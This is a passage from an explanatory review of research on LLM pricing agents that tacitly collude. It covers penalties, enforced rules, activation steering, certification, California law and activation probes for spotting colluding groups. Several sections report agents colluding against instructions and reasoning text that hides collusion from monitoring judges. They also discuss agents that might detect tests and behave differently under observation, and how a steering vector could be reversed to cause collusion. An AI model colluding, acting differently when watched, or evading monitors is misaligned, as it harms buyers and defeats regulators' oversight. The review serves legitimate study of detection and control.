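Without the book, retaliation cost the price cutter far more than it had gained, but with the book, the cut was profitable both immediately and later. This is partly automatic, because every seller forced to cut its price received the book and its guaranteed sales. In a more informative test, both sellers were free to set their prices from the start. Pairs trained with the book began at the same high prices as pairs trained without it but ended up charging about 0.13 less on average, and their prices were lower in 338 of 400 comparisons.

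Small order books did not work. Banerjee also varied the share of the market that a five-round book covered:

| Share of the market in the book | Average price |
|---|---|
| No book | 1.646 |
| 10% | 1.671 |
| 20% | 1.674 |
| 30% | 1.641 |
| 40% | 1.618 |
| 50% | 1.565 |

The small increases at 10% and 20% were not statistically significant. A book covering half of the market for a single round also had little effect, with an average price of 1.656. An operator would therefore need to sign up a large share of buyers for several rounds to expect any benefit.

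### A penalty that grows with the overcharge

A regulator can also make the high price itself less profitable. Garra tested this on two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, using a penalty based on Joseph Harrington's 2005 model of cartels that face an antitrust authority. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine does not.

Garra's rule has three parts. The first is a probability of detection, which depends on the price index:

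detection probability = 0.02 + 0.8 × (average index over the last 25 rounds − 0.2) + 0.5 × (rise in the index since the previous round).

Either bracket counts as zero if it is negative, and the total cannot exceed 1. There is no penalty in the first 24 rounds. The second part is a running total of damages for each seller:

damages = 0.9 × previous damages + 0.15 × (own price − 1.473) × units sold.

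The penalty is the detection probability multiplied by the damages. A price below 1.473 adds nothing to the penalty. Garra subtracted the penalty from the seller's profit in every round instead of drawing occasional fines at random, which would have made the results noisier.

If both sellers hold the same price for a long time, the rule has these effects on each seller's profit per round:

| Price | Price index | Profit before penalty | Penalty | Profit after penalty |
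|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 22.3 |
| 1.65 | 0.39 | 28.9 | 2.1 | 26.9 |
| 1.73 | 0.57 | 31.2 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
| 1.925 | 1 | 33.8 | 16.3 | 17.4 |

At the monopoly price, the penalty takes almost half of the profit and leaves each seller worse off than under competition. But two sellers who understood the rule could still profit from moderate collusion. By settling on a price of about 1.65, each could earn 4.6 more per round than by competing.

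The language models did not do this. Garra compared the penalty with no rule, with a warning, and with the entry of a third seller. The warning was a short addition to the prompt saying that an antitrust regulator monitored the market and might impose penalties. The table shows the results over the last 50 of 300 rounds under two prompts from Fish and colleagues, P1 and P2. P2 includes the reminder about undercutting.

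| Rule | Average price, P1 | Price index, P1 | P1 runs above the competitive price | Price index, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | −0.166 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | −0.044 |
| Damages | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | −0.091 |
| Random entrant | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 | −0.571 |

Damages brought the P1 price close to the competitive level, and the penalties averaged only 4.74% of the sellers' profit in the final rounds. Garra did not tell the agents about the rule, so they could learn of it only through their lower profits. A search of their written plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Most matches referred to sales lost to a cheaper rival or were part of longer words such as "refine". The agents seem to have treated the penalty as an ordinary feature of demand and moved towards prices that earned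 more.

These results are preliminary. Garra ran each combination of prompt and rule only seven times, with a single model. The gap between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant under the warning or damages, but with so few runs, the tests could easily have missed a real difference. Garra also chose the numbers in the formula by judgement, and other values could make the penalty weaker or stronger.

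### Adding a third seller

The entrant in Garra's experiment was a simple program that drew a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 each round. It did not try to undercut, follow or punish its rivals, but it still lowered prices more than the damages rule did.

Part of the fall in price came from ordinary competition. A third seller takes customers from the other two whether or not they are colluding, which lowers the competitive price for those two from 1.473 to 1.389. Garra measured the price index against this lower benchmark and a new monopoly price of 1.563. The drop in the competitive price accounts for 0.084 of the 0.405 fall in the P1 price.

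The entrant also seems to have made the two original sellers less responsive to each other's prices. Under P1 without a rule, a seller's price moved by about 0.17 for each unit of change in its rival's previous price. With the entrant, it moved by 0.02, too little to distinguish from zero. The agents also mentioned price wars less often in their plans, in 160 sentences across both prompts, compared with 503 under the warning and 670 under damages.

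Prices below the competitive level aren't necessarily a success, since the sellers would have earned more by charging slightly higher prices. Adding a seller is also difficult. A regulator can order a fine, but entry requires a company with goods to sell and a reason to stay in the market.

### Rules on paper and rules with fines

Garra's warning had some effect even without a penalty. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison between stated and enforced rules in *Institutional AI*. Their sellers are in Cournot competition, which means they choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and the price falls as total output rises.

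Two firms can each make two products, and each firm has the lower cost for one of them. Each product costs 40 per unit for the lower-cost firm and 50 for the other. The price of each product is 100 minus half of its total output. Under competition, both firms make both products, each price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. Each firm then has a monopoly on one product, although the two may never have exchanged a message.

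Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this market 90 times under each of three conditions, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in mixed pairs. The first condition had no rules. In the second, every prompt included a "constitution" that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, with a notice that someone might be monitoring the agents.

In the third, a program monitored the firms' output and market shares and enforced published rules. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. It could regain good standing by spreading its production across both products. Every round, each firm saw its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

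| | No rules | Written rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The enforced rules lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The written rules had little effect overall, and GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when it received them.

According to the paper, a penalty deters collusion if its size multiplied by the chance of punishment is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In this market, the gain is about 356 per round. The smallest fine, 35% of a profit of 1,800, is 630, so it is enough if the firm pays it in at least 57% of the rounds in which it colludes. With a 75% fine, about 26% of rounds would be enough.

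The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took at least one of these steps in 81 of the 90 runs. The fines alone may not explain the improvement, because the notices also included instructions to diversify and avoid dividing the market. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would have separated the two effects.

More seriously, the collusion score measures how far the firms specialise and how concentrated each product's sales are, which is also most of what the program punishes. Firms can lower their score without lowering prices. If each firm made 30 units of each product, both prices would still be 70, each firm would earn 1,500, and the score would be 0. The program also checks for firms whose output stays unusually similar, so it might catch this arrangement, but the score would not. Average profit was 16% lower under enforcement than without rules,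 but that figure includes the fines. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that enforcement stopped firms from dividing the market, but weaker evidence of what consumers paid.

Written rules may work better with some models than with others. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues told GPT-5.4 sellers in the pricing game to avoid collusion. The sellers' average price fell from 1.554 to 1.474 and their profit gain fell from 0.202 to zero, almost exactly the competitive outcome. The same instruction had raised prices when the sellers ran on a small DeepSeek model. A platform that relies on written rules would need to test them on every model its sellers use, and again whenever a seller changes model.

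### A language model that sets the fines

Riemer and colleagues also replaced the fixed rule with a judge. They gave the small DeepSeek model the role of a "Warden", which saw the firms' past prices and profits and decided how much to fine each one. The sellers ran on the same model. Sellers with the standard instruction to maximise profit achieved the following results, with 95% confidence intervals:

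| | Profit gain without the Warden | Profit gain with the Warden | Share of profit taken in fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 0.442 ± 0.136 | 0.393 ± 0.218 | 4.2% |
| Three sellers | 0.154 ± 0.086 | 0.308 ± 0.139 | 2.8% |

The average profit gain fell slightly with two sellers and doubled with three, but the intervals are wide enough that both changes could be due to chance. The results were no clearer with prompts that encouraged collusion. Across the six combinations of prompt and number of sellers, the profit gain fell in three and rose in three. Riemer and colleagues came much closer to the competitive outcome by steering the sellers' activations.

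Garra's formula worked and the Warden did not, although both took between 4% and 5% of profit from two sellers on average. Deterrence depends on how the fine changes with the price. Garra's penalty takes nothing at the competitive price, 17% of profit at 1.73 and 48% at the monopoly price, so a seller can reduce it by charging less. If the Warden took 4% of profit whatever the sellers charged, all three profits in the condition for lasting collusion would shrink by 4%, so neither the threshold nor the most profitable price would change.

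The Warden's instructions probably contributed. They made low prices its top priority but also required it to "fine the firms as little as possible" and to have minimal impact on their profits. Fines that barely affect a firm's profit do little to deter it. A fixed formula is also easier for sellers to learn from, because the same behaviour always leads to the same penalty. When fines vary between rounds for no clear reason, a seller cannot tell which price would avoid them.

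The Warden also had less information. Garra's formula contains the exact competitive and monopoly prices, whereas the Warden had to estimate a fair price from past prices and profits. Finally, Garra's sellers ran on a much larger model and kept written notes, so they may have been better at learning from their profits. A fair test would use the same sellers for both, give the Warden the same benchmark prices, and allow it to impose fines as large as the formula's.

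None of these experiments tested whether penalties can end collusion that has already formed, because monitoring began at or near the start of each run.

### Penalties without known benchmarks

A real regulator does not know the competitive price, because calculating it requires knowing each firm's costs and how customers respond to every price, and both change over time. Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure the profit gain in a real market, because demand is unknown. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' monitoring program needs only public data on output and market shares while it runs, but they set its alarm thresholds using the competitive and monopoly outcomes, which they could calculate because they had designed the market.

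If the regulator sets the benchmark too low, the formula can penalize sellers who aren't colluding. Suppose the cost of each unit in Garra's market rises from 1 to 1.2 and the regulator doesn't notice. Competing sellers would then charge about 1.65, but the formula would still use 1.473 as the competitive price and take about 10% of their profit. If the regulator instead set the benchmark too high, at 1.60, sellers could collude to charge up to about 1.66 and pay almost no penalty.

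The order book avoids much of this problem because it compares a seller's offer only with recent prices, which anyone can observe, so the operator never has to decide whether those prices are collusive. The operator still has to choose how large a discount to require. In Banerjee's simulations the discount is three steps, or about half the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. With prices at 1.646, a seller would have to offer 1.41 or less, which is below the competitive price. An operator that doesn't know the range of plausible prices could easily require a discount that no seller would accept or one too small to have any effect.

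A seller may refuse to fix its price for several rounds if its costs could rise, so Banerjee suggests tying the contract price to a public index. For example, a petrol station could promise a fixed margin over the wholesale price and qualify for the book by offering a smaller margin than usual.

Another option is to audit how a seller responds to its market instead of how much it charges. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes checking a seller's records for signs that it could have earned more by pricing differently. Banerjee tested a later version of this audit on a program that was designed to compete and whose prices were almost exactly competitive. The program still could not pass after 10,000 rounds, because the audit required a score below 0.1 and the allowance for statistical error alone was about 481. This was a single trial in one simulated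 market, but it suggests that honest sellers might need far longer records than most could provide.

Riemer and colleagues want regulators to certify AI agents in simulated markets, where the benchmark prices are known, before companies can use them to set real prices. An agent would have to price close to the competitive level against a range of opponents, including known colluders, and its certificate would lapse if the agent's owner changed the prompt or retrained the model. The test would have to stay secret and change often so that developers could not train agents to pass it. Even then, an agent might detect the test and compete only while it lasted, as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when they detected a laboratory test.

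## Steering a pricing model towards competition

Of all the methods Riemer and colleagues tried on the small DeepSeek model, including the Warden's fines, only steering its activations brought both prices and profits close to the competitive level.

The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out its reasoning before it sets a price. Two copies played the logit pricing game for 300 rounds. Both were instructed to maximise their users' long-run profit. Every run started with random prices within 0.05 of the competitive price, so any collusion had to develop during play. The researchers ran each setting 20 times.

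### Building the vector

A steering vector needs examples of collusive and competitive behaviour, but a single price is hard to label. A price of 1.60 may be a step up towards collusion or a cut that ends it. Riemer and colleagues therefore labelled each round by what tended to follow it:

1. They ran ten games of 300 rounds with unsteered agents and saved every round.
2. They returned to each saved round and played the next ten rounds ten times over. The average profit gain in these replays estimates where the market was heading.
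3. They picked the 50 rounds that moved this estimate most towards collusion and the 50 that moved it most towards competition. They left out the first two rounds of each run, which always had an outsized effect.
4. They fed the model the prompt and the agent's reasoning from each chosen round and recorded the activations. They averaged these over the reasoning text only, because the prompt contains details of the particular game.
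5. They subtracted the competitive activations from the collusive ones, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length 1.
6. They added a multiple of this vector to the activations at layer 18 of the model's 28 layers whenever the model generated a new piece of text.

The second step alone takes about 300,000 simulated rounds. The last two steps are simple arithmetic. Let h(high, i) and h(low, i) be the averaged activations for the i-th collusive and the i-th competitive example. Each is a list of 3,584 numbers. With N examples of each kind, the steering vector is

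v = (1/N) × the sum over i of [h(high, i) − h(low, i)], divided by its own length.

Steering then replaces the activations h at layer 18 with

h + m × v,

where m is the steering strength. A positive m pushes the model towards collusion and a negative m towards competition. If a layer had only two activations and the average difference were (3, 4), the length would be 5 and the vector (0.6, 0.8). A strength of −50 would then add (−30, −40).

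How closely profit gain followed steering strength depended heavily on the choice of layer. Riemer and colleagues found a correlation between the two of 0.81 at layer 12, 0.97 at layer 18 and about zero at layer 26. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

The paper describes the third step in two ways. The main text ranks rounds by how much they changed the expected profit gain, while an appendix ranks them by the expected profit gain itself. Under the second method, some "collusive" examples could come from agents that had only inherited high prices from earlier rounds, so the vector would partly represent the state of the market instead of the agent's decision.

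### Prices and profits under steering

The table below gives the results when both sellers were steered equally, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives the probability that a second language model answered "Yes" when Riemer and colleagues showed it the agent's reasoning and asked whether the agent was colluding.

| Steering strength | Average price | Profit gain | Judge's probability of "Yes" |
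|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1.494 ± 0.013 | 0.013 ± 0.042 | 32.4% |
| −35 | 1.506 ± 0.025 | 0.045 ± 0.073 | 33.6% |
| −15 | 1.529 ± 0.051 | 0.162 ± 0.154 | 32.8% |
| 0 | 1.669 ± 0.070 | 0.442 ± 0.136 | 34.3% |
| +15 | 1.675 ± 0.121 | 0.400 ± 0.221 | 33.5% |
| +35 | 1.738 ± 0.083 | 0.625 ± 0.111 | 32.4% |
| +50 | 1.766 ± 0.026 | 0.781 ± 0.044 | 33.7% |

At a steering strength of −50, the sellers were almost exactly competitive on both measures, with a price index of 0.05. A strength of −15 was enough to remove more than 60% of the profit gain. At +50, the sellers colluded more profitably than in any other experiment in the paper. Sellers explicitly prompted to collude charged slightly more, 1.782 on average, but reached a profit gain of only 0.611.

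### Reasoning text as evidence of collusion

The judge's answers barely changed while the profit gain rose from 0.013 to 0.781. To check whether this result depended on the choice of judge, Riemer and colleagues repeated the test with seven language models. Across them, the correlation between steering strength and the probability of "Yes" was 0.025. When the judges instead scored the likelihood of collusion from 1 to 10, the correlation was −0.277. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

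These averages hide the fact that some judges' scores did change with steering, but in the wrong direction. Llama-3.3-70B's average score fell from 7.60 for the most competitive agents to 3.22 for the most collusive, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 4.66 to 2.68. Both scores dropped at every step. The reasoning text must therefore have changed with the steering, and an investigator who knew the scores were reversed could have ranked the settings perfectly, but no investigator would know that in advance. On a narrower question, the first judge's answers moved slightly in the right direction. Its probability that the reasoning favoured a price increase rose from 49.5% at −50 to 54.4% at +50.

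Steering also forcibly breaks the usual connection between reasoning and price, so a failure to detect it does not prove that ordinary agents' reasoning is uninformative. However, some of the paper's evidence comes from unsteered agents. In one test, the prompt suggested cooperating with the competitor but did not use the word "collude". Adding a notice that the government was monitoring the agent's thoughts raised the profit gain from 0.323 to 0.621, while the judge's probability of "Yes" barely changed, from 35.8% to 35.9%. The judge's ratings did rise when a prompt openly ordered collusion. Its probability of "Yes" was then 42.0%, and its average score was 6.35 instead of 3.42.

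Someone reading an agent's reasoning may thus catch collusion that its owner ordered but miss collusion that arises without an order. This matters for competition law, which depends on evidence of an agreement or intent. The reason for building probes is that the activations might hold a clearer signal than the text.

### Other price scales and other models

Riemer and colleagues tested the vector in markets where each unit costs 3.2 or 10 to make instead of 1. The correlation between steering strength and profit gain stayed high, at 0.971 and 0.864. The correlation between steering strength and price fell from 0.951 in the original market to 0.888 at a unit cost of 3.2 and 0.461 at a unit cost of 10. The last correlation is not statistically significant.

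These markets differ from the original game in their competitive margins as well as their units. At a cost of 10, the paper lists a competitive price of 10.49, which is 5% above cost, compared with 47% in the original game. The results are also only correlations, so they do not show whether a strength of −50 lowered prices to the competitive level.

For a different family of models, Alibaba's Qwen3, the researchers reused the reasoning text they had already collected and computed a new vector for each model. They steered each one about two-thirds of the way through its layers. At −50, the results were:

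| Model | Correlation of strength with profit gain | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.685 (not significant) | 1.575 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.943 | 1.480 | −0.007 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.902 | 1.508 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.939 | 1.569 | −0.001 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.953 | 1.486 | 0.025 |

Riemer and colleagues attribute the weak result for the smallest model to its poor grasp of the pricing game. The 14B model's failure is less obvious. Its profit gain was zero, but its buyers paid 1.569, a price index of 0.21, so steering had removed the reward for collusion without giving buyers the full benefit. This combination of competitive profits and above-competitive prices is possible only when sellers price erratically or unevenly. The paper reports no unsteered prices for the Qwen3 models, so readers cannot work out how much of each result steering caused.

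### Steering only some of the agents

A vector can act only on the agents that carry it. Riemer and colleagues varied how many did:

| Agents steered | Correlation of strength with profit gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.925 | 0.003 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.974 | below 0.001 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.488 | 0.27 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.822 | 0.02 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.914 | 0.004 |

The steering vector came from games with two sellers, and it also worked in games with three when all three were steered. When only one of the three was steered, the correlation was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.27). If steering had no effect, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 27% of the time.

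The data are too limited to establish whether steering one seller in three works. Each correlation is calculated from only seven points, one for each steering strength, so a standard 95% confidence interval around 0.488 runs from about −0.42 to 0.91. That range allows for both a useless vector and one that works almost as consistently as steering all three sellers.

The high correlations need the same caution, because a correlation measures how consistently profit gain changes with steering strength, not how much it changes. If steering one of two agents lowered the profit gain from 0.44 to 0.43 in even steps, the correlation would be perfect, but buyers would notice no difference. Prices and profits at each steering strength would show the size of the effect, but the paper reports them only for two steered sellers. It therefore remains unclear how well this method works when steered and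 unsteered agents compete.

### Telling the model not to collude

Writing an instruction takes much less work than building a steering vector, and Riemer and colleagues tried several instructions. In one prompt, they told the agent to "avoid both intentional and tacit collusion with competitors". One longer version added Wikipedia's account of how cartels work, and another added a warning that penalties could be catastrophic for the user's business.

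| Instruction | DeepSeek 7B: price | DeepSeek 7B: profit gain | GPT-5.4: price | GPT-5.4: profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.669 | 0.442 | 1.554 | 0.202 |
| … and avoid collusion | 1.900 | 0.188 | 1.474 | 0.000 |
| … with an account of cartels | 2.068 | 0.013 | 1.474 | 0.001 |
| … with a warning about penalties | 1.957 | 0.211 | 1.474 | 0.000 |

The DeepSeek model's profit gain with the account of cartels was 0.013, the same as with steering at −50. But buyers paid 2.068 with the account, more than a monopolist would charge, and only 1.494 with steering. The high prices lost the sellers so many sales that their profits fell to the competitive level.

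Riemer and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the small model less rational, and GPT-5.4's results support this explanation. Presenting price and profit as abstract variables in a maths problem did not help the small model either, and the average price rose to 2.829.

Other models react differently. Garra's warning only partly worked on DeepSeek-V3.1. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an anti-collusion prompt pushed prices to around 1.03 to 1.05, well below the competitive level and close to cost. Such low prices are good for buyers in the short run, but a firm would not keep using an agent that earned it almost nothing.

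The case for steering is strongest for models on which instructions fail. With GPT-5.4, a one-sentence instruction did at least as well as the steering vector did on the 7B model. Steering also requires access to the model's activations. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers has this access, but a firm that rents a closed model would have to rely on the provider.

### Who would keep the vector switched on?

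The owner of a steered agent can switch the vector off or reverse it by changing one number. Converting the reported profit gains into profits shows what two owners stand to gain:

| Steering of both sellers | Profit per round, each |
|---|---|
| −50 | 22.4 |
| None | 27.4 |
| +50 | 31.2 |

Steering towards competition reduces each owner's profit by about 18% from the unsteered level. Reversing the sign would turn this published method for preventing collusion into a method for producing it, and would raise profit to 14% above the unsteered level. The judges' results suggest that the agents' reasoning would not reveal the change.

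An owner acting alone has less reason to switch off the vector. Under the demand formula, a seller whose rival stays at 1.494 gains almost nothing by moving away from that price. Switching off the vector pays only if the rival's price also rises, either because the rival has switched off its vector too or because its steered agent still responds to higher prices. The correlations for partial steering do not show which of these agents would follow a price increase.

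Steering might also damage the model's judgement. Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that adding the same vector to every piece of text can make a model less competent and coherent, and they point to newer methods that correct only the activations that point in the wrong direction. They tested their own steered agents only on the pricing game. There, the steady prices at −50 and the near-competitive profits are reassuring. Prices also levelled off just above 1.473 as steering grew stronger, which probably would not have happened if the vector simply pushed the model to charge less.

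However, the opening round of random prices started every run near the competitive price, so an agent that had only become reluctant to change its price would look as competitive as one that had worked out the right price. Changing costs halfway through a run would distinguish the two, because only a competitive agent would adjust its price.

### Pressure back towards collusion

Even an owner with no wish to collude will want to raise an agent's profits, and automatic tools now do this by rewriting the agent's prompt. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, studied the effects of this with two GPT-5.2 agents that set prices in four simulated markets for 30 rounds each. Another language model then read the records and revised an initially empty set of strategic advice that the agents shared. Tian repeated this cycle three times. The revising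 model's instructions ruled out specific prices and secret signals, so the advice had to be general.

The revised advice was for each agent to track its price relative to its competitor's, avoid ties, and wait for a second bad result before reacting to a dip. When competitors' prices drifted upwards, the agent was to "ratchet" its own price up too. The advice doesn't mention an agreement, but two sellers who follow each other's price increases and overlook a single bad round have much of what they need for tacit collusion.

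The agents' prices were already above the competitive level before any revision, and their total profit did not change significantly afterwards. However, the agents' profits were significantly closer to their individual monopoly levels after the third revision than at the start (p = 0.03), and prices were steadier. Since Tian compared several rounds on two measures, a single p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence. The agents behaved similarly in four markets that the revising model had not seen.

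The set-up also favoured coordination. Both sellers used the same advice, and the revising model was given both sellers' private sales and profits and revised the advice to raise their combined profit. Independent firms would each optimise their own prompt for their own profit. The study is therefore better evidence about competing firms that buy optimised prompts from the same supplier than about firms that each improve their own agent. Some of the final advice was also competitive, such as the recommendation to price clearly below the market leader.

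The study did not test whether optimisation would undo a steering vector or an instruction to avoid collusion, because none of its agents had either. But it shows how this could happen. An optimiser that selects wording by profit could keep wording that weakens the restraint, even if nobody at the firm intends it.

### The case for certification

In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington described two ways to police pricing algorithms: examining how an algorithm reaches its decisions, or testing how it behaves in simulated markets. Riemer and colleagues argue that their results rule out the first for reasoning agents. Prompts are weak evidence of a firm's intentions if agents collude despite being told not to, and reasoning text is weak evidence of the agent's intentions. They therefore want the law to presume that such agents will collude unless the firms using them can show otherwise in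 a simulated market.

A certificate would depend on both prices and profits, because the cartel prompt shows that an agent can pass a test based on profit alone while overcharging its buyers. It could be narrow, covering one product, prompt, price range and region, or broad, covering a model in many uses. Steering transfers across price scales and models, which makes broad certification more plausible but also shows how easily somebody could alter a certified agent. Riemer and colleagues therefore want a certified method to generalise from a small amount of data that others can audit, preserve the agent's economic competence and be difficult for the firm to reverse secretly. The steering vector partly meets the first requirement, but a firm could reverse it secretly without much difficulty. They leave the search for a method that meets all three requirements to future work.

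An agent that competes only during the test may be hard to catch. If its reasoning can look the same whether or not it is colluding, it may also look the same whether or not it has noticed the test. Riemer and colleagues suggest using probes on the model's activations to detect whether it treats the situation as a test, then steering it to behave as it would in normal use. They did not try this, but when they told agents that the government was monitoring their behaviour, the average profit gain fell from 0.442 to 0.278. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is at most a hint that agents price differently under observation.

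Collusion in Riemer and colleagues' simulated market persisted when they made demand unpredictable. With random swings in demand of up to 15%, 35% and 50%, the profit gain was 0.483, 0.453 and 0.461, about the same as without them. This partly answers critics who would dismiss the collusion as a product of the simplified setting. Riemer and colleagues also argue that real markets have features that help sellers coordinate, such as predictable seasons and stable competitors, and that rejecting simulations would leave regulators with no way to study the problem. But with three agents the profit gain was only 0.154, which supports the critics' view that collusion may fade in markets with more sellers.

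A second objection is that the law allows people to collude tacitly. A petrol station may match the prices of the one across the road, so a stricter rule for software seems inconsistent. Riemer and colleagues answer that the law tolerates tacit collusion because it is hard to sustain and hard to prove, and that it is no longer hard to sustain when AI agents do it. This is a good reason to reconsider the rule, but it depends on the agents being much better at tacit collusion than people, which the experiments did not test because they did not include people.

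Others think existing competition law can adapt, for instance by judging firms by the effects of their prices instead of by what the firms intended. But high prices can have innocent causes, so a regulator who punished them would sometimes punish honest firms. Certification avoids this problem, but it assumes that the agent behaves in real markets as it did in the test.

Riemer and colleagues doubt that firms will stop collusion themselves through technical safeguards or competition between AI suppliers. They argue that a firm has no reason to prefer a supplier whose agent earns it less, and that technical safeguards are unreliable because collusion survived randomness and explicit instructions. GPT-5.4, however, followed the instructions perfectly, which suggests that certification could be quick for some models and that a general presumption of collusion may be too broad.

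### California's AB 325

Riemer and colleagues cite a new California law as a sign that certification is politically possible. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) amended the Cartwright Act, the state's main competition law since 1907, and took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more persons that relies on competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term.

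The law prohibits using or distributing these algorithms as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others into adopting their recommendations, but it does not ban the algorithms themselves. It also makes lawsuits easier to start. A complaint needs to make an agreement plausible, but no longer has to include facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently.

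According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), courts applying federal law had often dismissed cases about pricing algorithms at this first stage, before the plaintiffs could obtain internal evidence. It is uncertain how much the new rule changes. In *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expects defendants to argue that little has changed. A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is more, and introduced civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

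The law mainly targets shared software, such as the rent-setting service RealPage. The US Department of Justice and several states, including California, sued RealPage over alleged price fixing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325* (2025) recounts a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who recommended replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to collect every competitor's confidential price strategy and then tell them all what to charge, software probably isn't either. Tian's revising model, which read both sellers' private records and gave both the same advice, would have trouble passing this test if rival firms knowingly used the model.

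Public data can also fall within the definition. Supporters of the law argued that even public prices can help firms collude if the same software processes them for every competitor. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected that price fixing was already illegal and that vague definitions would discourage firms from using ordinary pricing software, which can make prices more responsive to supply and demand.

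Two firms that separately download the DeepSeek model and give it each other's public prices might be using a common pricing algorithm, since the definition covers any technology with two or more users. But according to the legislature's analysis, firms' own proprietary tools are unaffected, and a court would have to decide whether the downloaded model is a common algorithm or a proprietary tool. Even if the definition applied, the firms would break this law only by making an agreement or coercing someone, and agents that end up at high prices by reacting to each other's prices do neither.

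Making a lawsuit easier to start helps only if the plaintiff can then find proof. In a case about reasoning agents, the internal evidence would include prompts and reasoning text. The prompts might contain nothing worse than an instruction to maximise profit, or even an order not to collude. The judges in Riemer and colleagues' experiments could not find the collusion in the text.

California has since passed another competition law, AB 1776, which takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Wiley explains in *California Enacts COMPETE Act, Extending Reach of State Antitrust Enforcement* that the law covers monopolisation by a single firm and requires the government to prove substantial market power. Two mid-sized sellers whose agents keep prices high without an agreement would probably fall outside both laws. AB 325 also does not require anyone to test a pricing agent before using it.

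## Detecting a colluding group from its activations

A platform could leave the agents alone until it finds a colluding group, then steer, fine or exclude its members, rather than rely on owners to keep a steering vector switched on. It would first have to identify the members.

Collusion may not be detectable from one agent alone. In the logit pricing game, a price of 1.66 could be a sign of collusion, but it is also the best price for undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* describes bidders whose bids look competitive when examined separately, even though the seller still loses money. Lee and Park (2026) tested nine pricing models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and concluded that reasoning text is not a safe way to detect collusion either.

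### From one agent's score to a group's

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, look for collusion in the activations of a whole group. They begin with a probe that scores each agent separately:

1. They run simulated committees in which two of the four members have secret instructions to collude.
2. They record each member's activations at the end of its public messages, in five layers near the middle of the model.
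3. They fit a simple classifier that separates the colluders from the honest members. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form a direction d.
4. They score a new agent by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in d and adding up the results.

If a layer had only two activations, (2, 1), and the direction were (0.6, 0.8), the score would be 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

The monitor then turns the group's data into a single number and raises an alarm if that number is high enough. Rose and colleagues tested five ways of doing this with groups of four:

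| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score in the group |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest |
| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier trained on the spread, range, split and average of the scores |
| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier trained on all four agents' activations, in order of score |
| Activation Alignment | How similar the agents' activations are to one another |

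### A worked example with four agents

Suppose agents' scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for honest agents and 2 for colluders. Agents A, B, C and D score 1.8, 1.6, 0.1 and −0.5.

A's score is weak evidence of collusion, since about 14% of honest groups of four contain a score of 1.8 or more. Only 1.7% of honest groups contain two scores of at least 1.6.

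A likelihood ratio makes this comparison exact. It measures how many times more probable the observed scores are if a particular pair is colluding than if nobody is. For a pair with scores x and y, it equals

e^(2(x + y) − 4).

| Pair | Sum of scores | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.4 | 16.4 |
| A and C | 1.9 | 0.82 |
| B and C | 1.7 | 0.55 |
| A and D | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| B and D | 1.1 | 0.17 |
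| C and D | −0.4 | 0.01 |

The monitor doesn't know which pair to suspect, so it can use either the largest of the six ratios, 16.4, or their average, 3.0. The largest ratio needs a higher alarm threshold, because one of the six pairs will often look suspicious by chance. *On combinatorial testing problems* (Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues, 2010) shows that raising an alarm whenever the average exceeds 1 minimises the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. This result assumes that every pair is equally likely to collude and that the monitor knows both the number of colluders and how far their scores rise.

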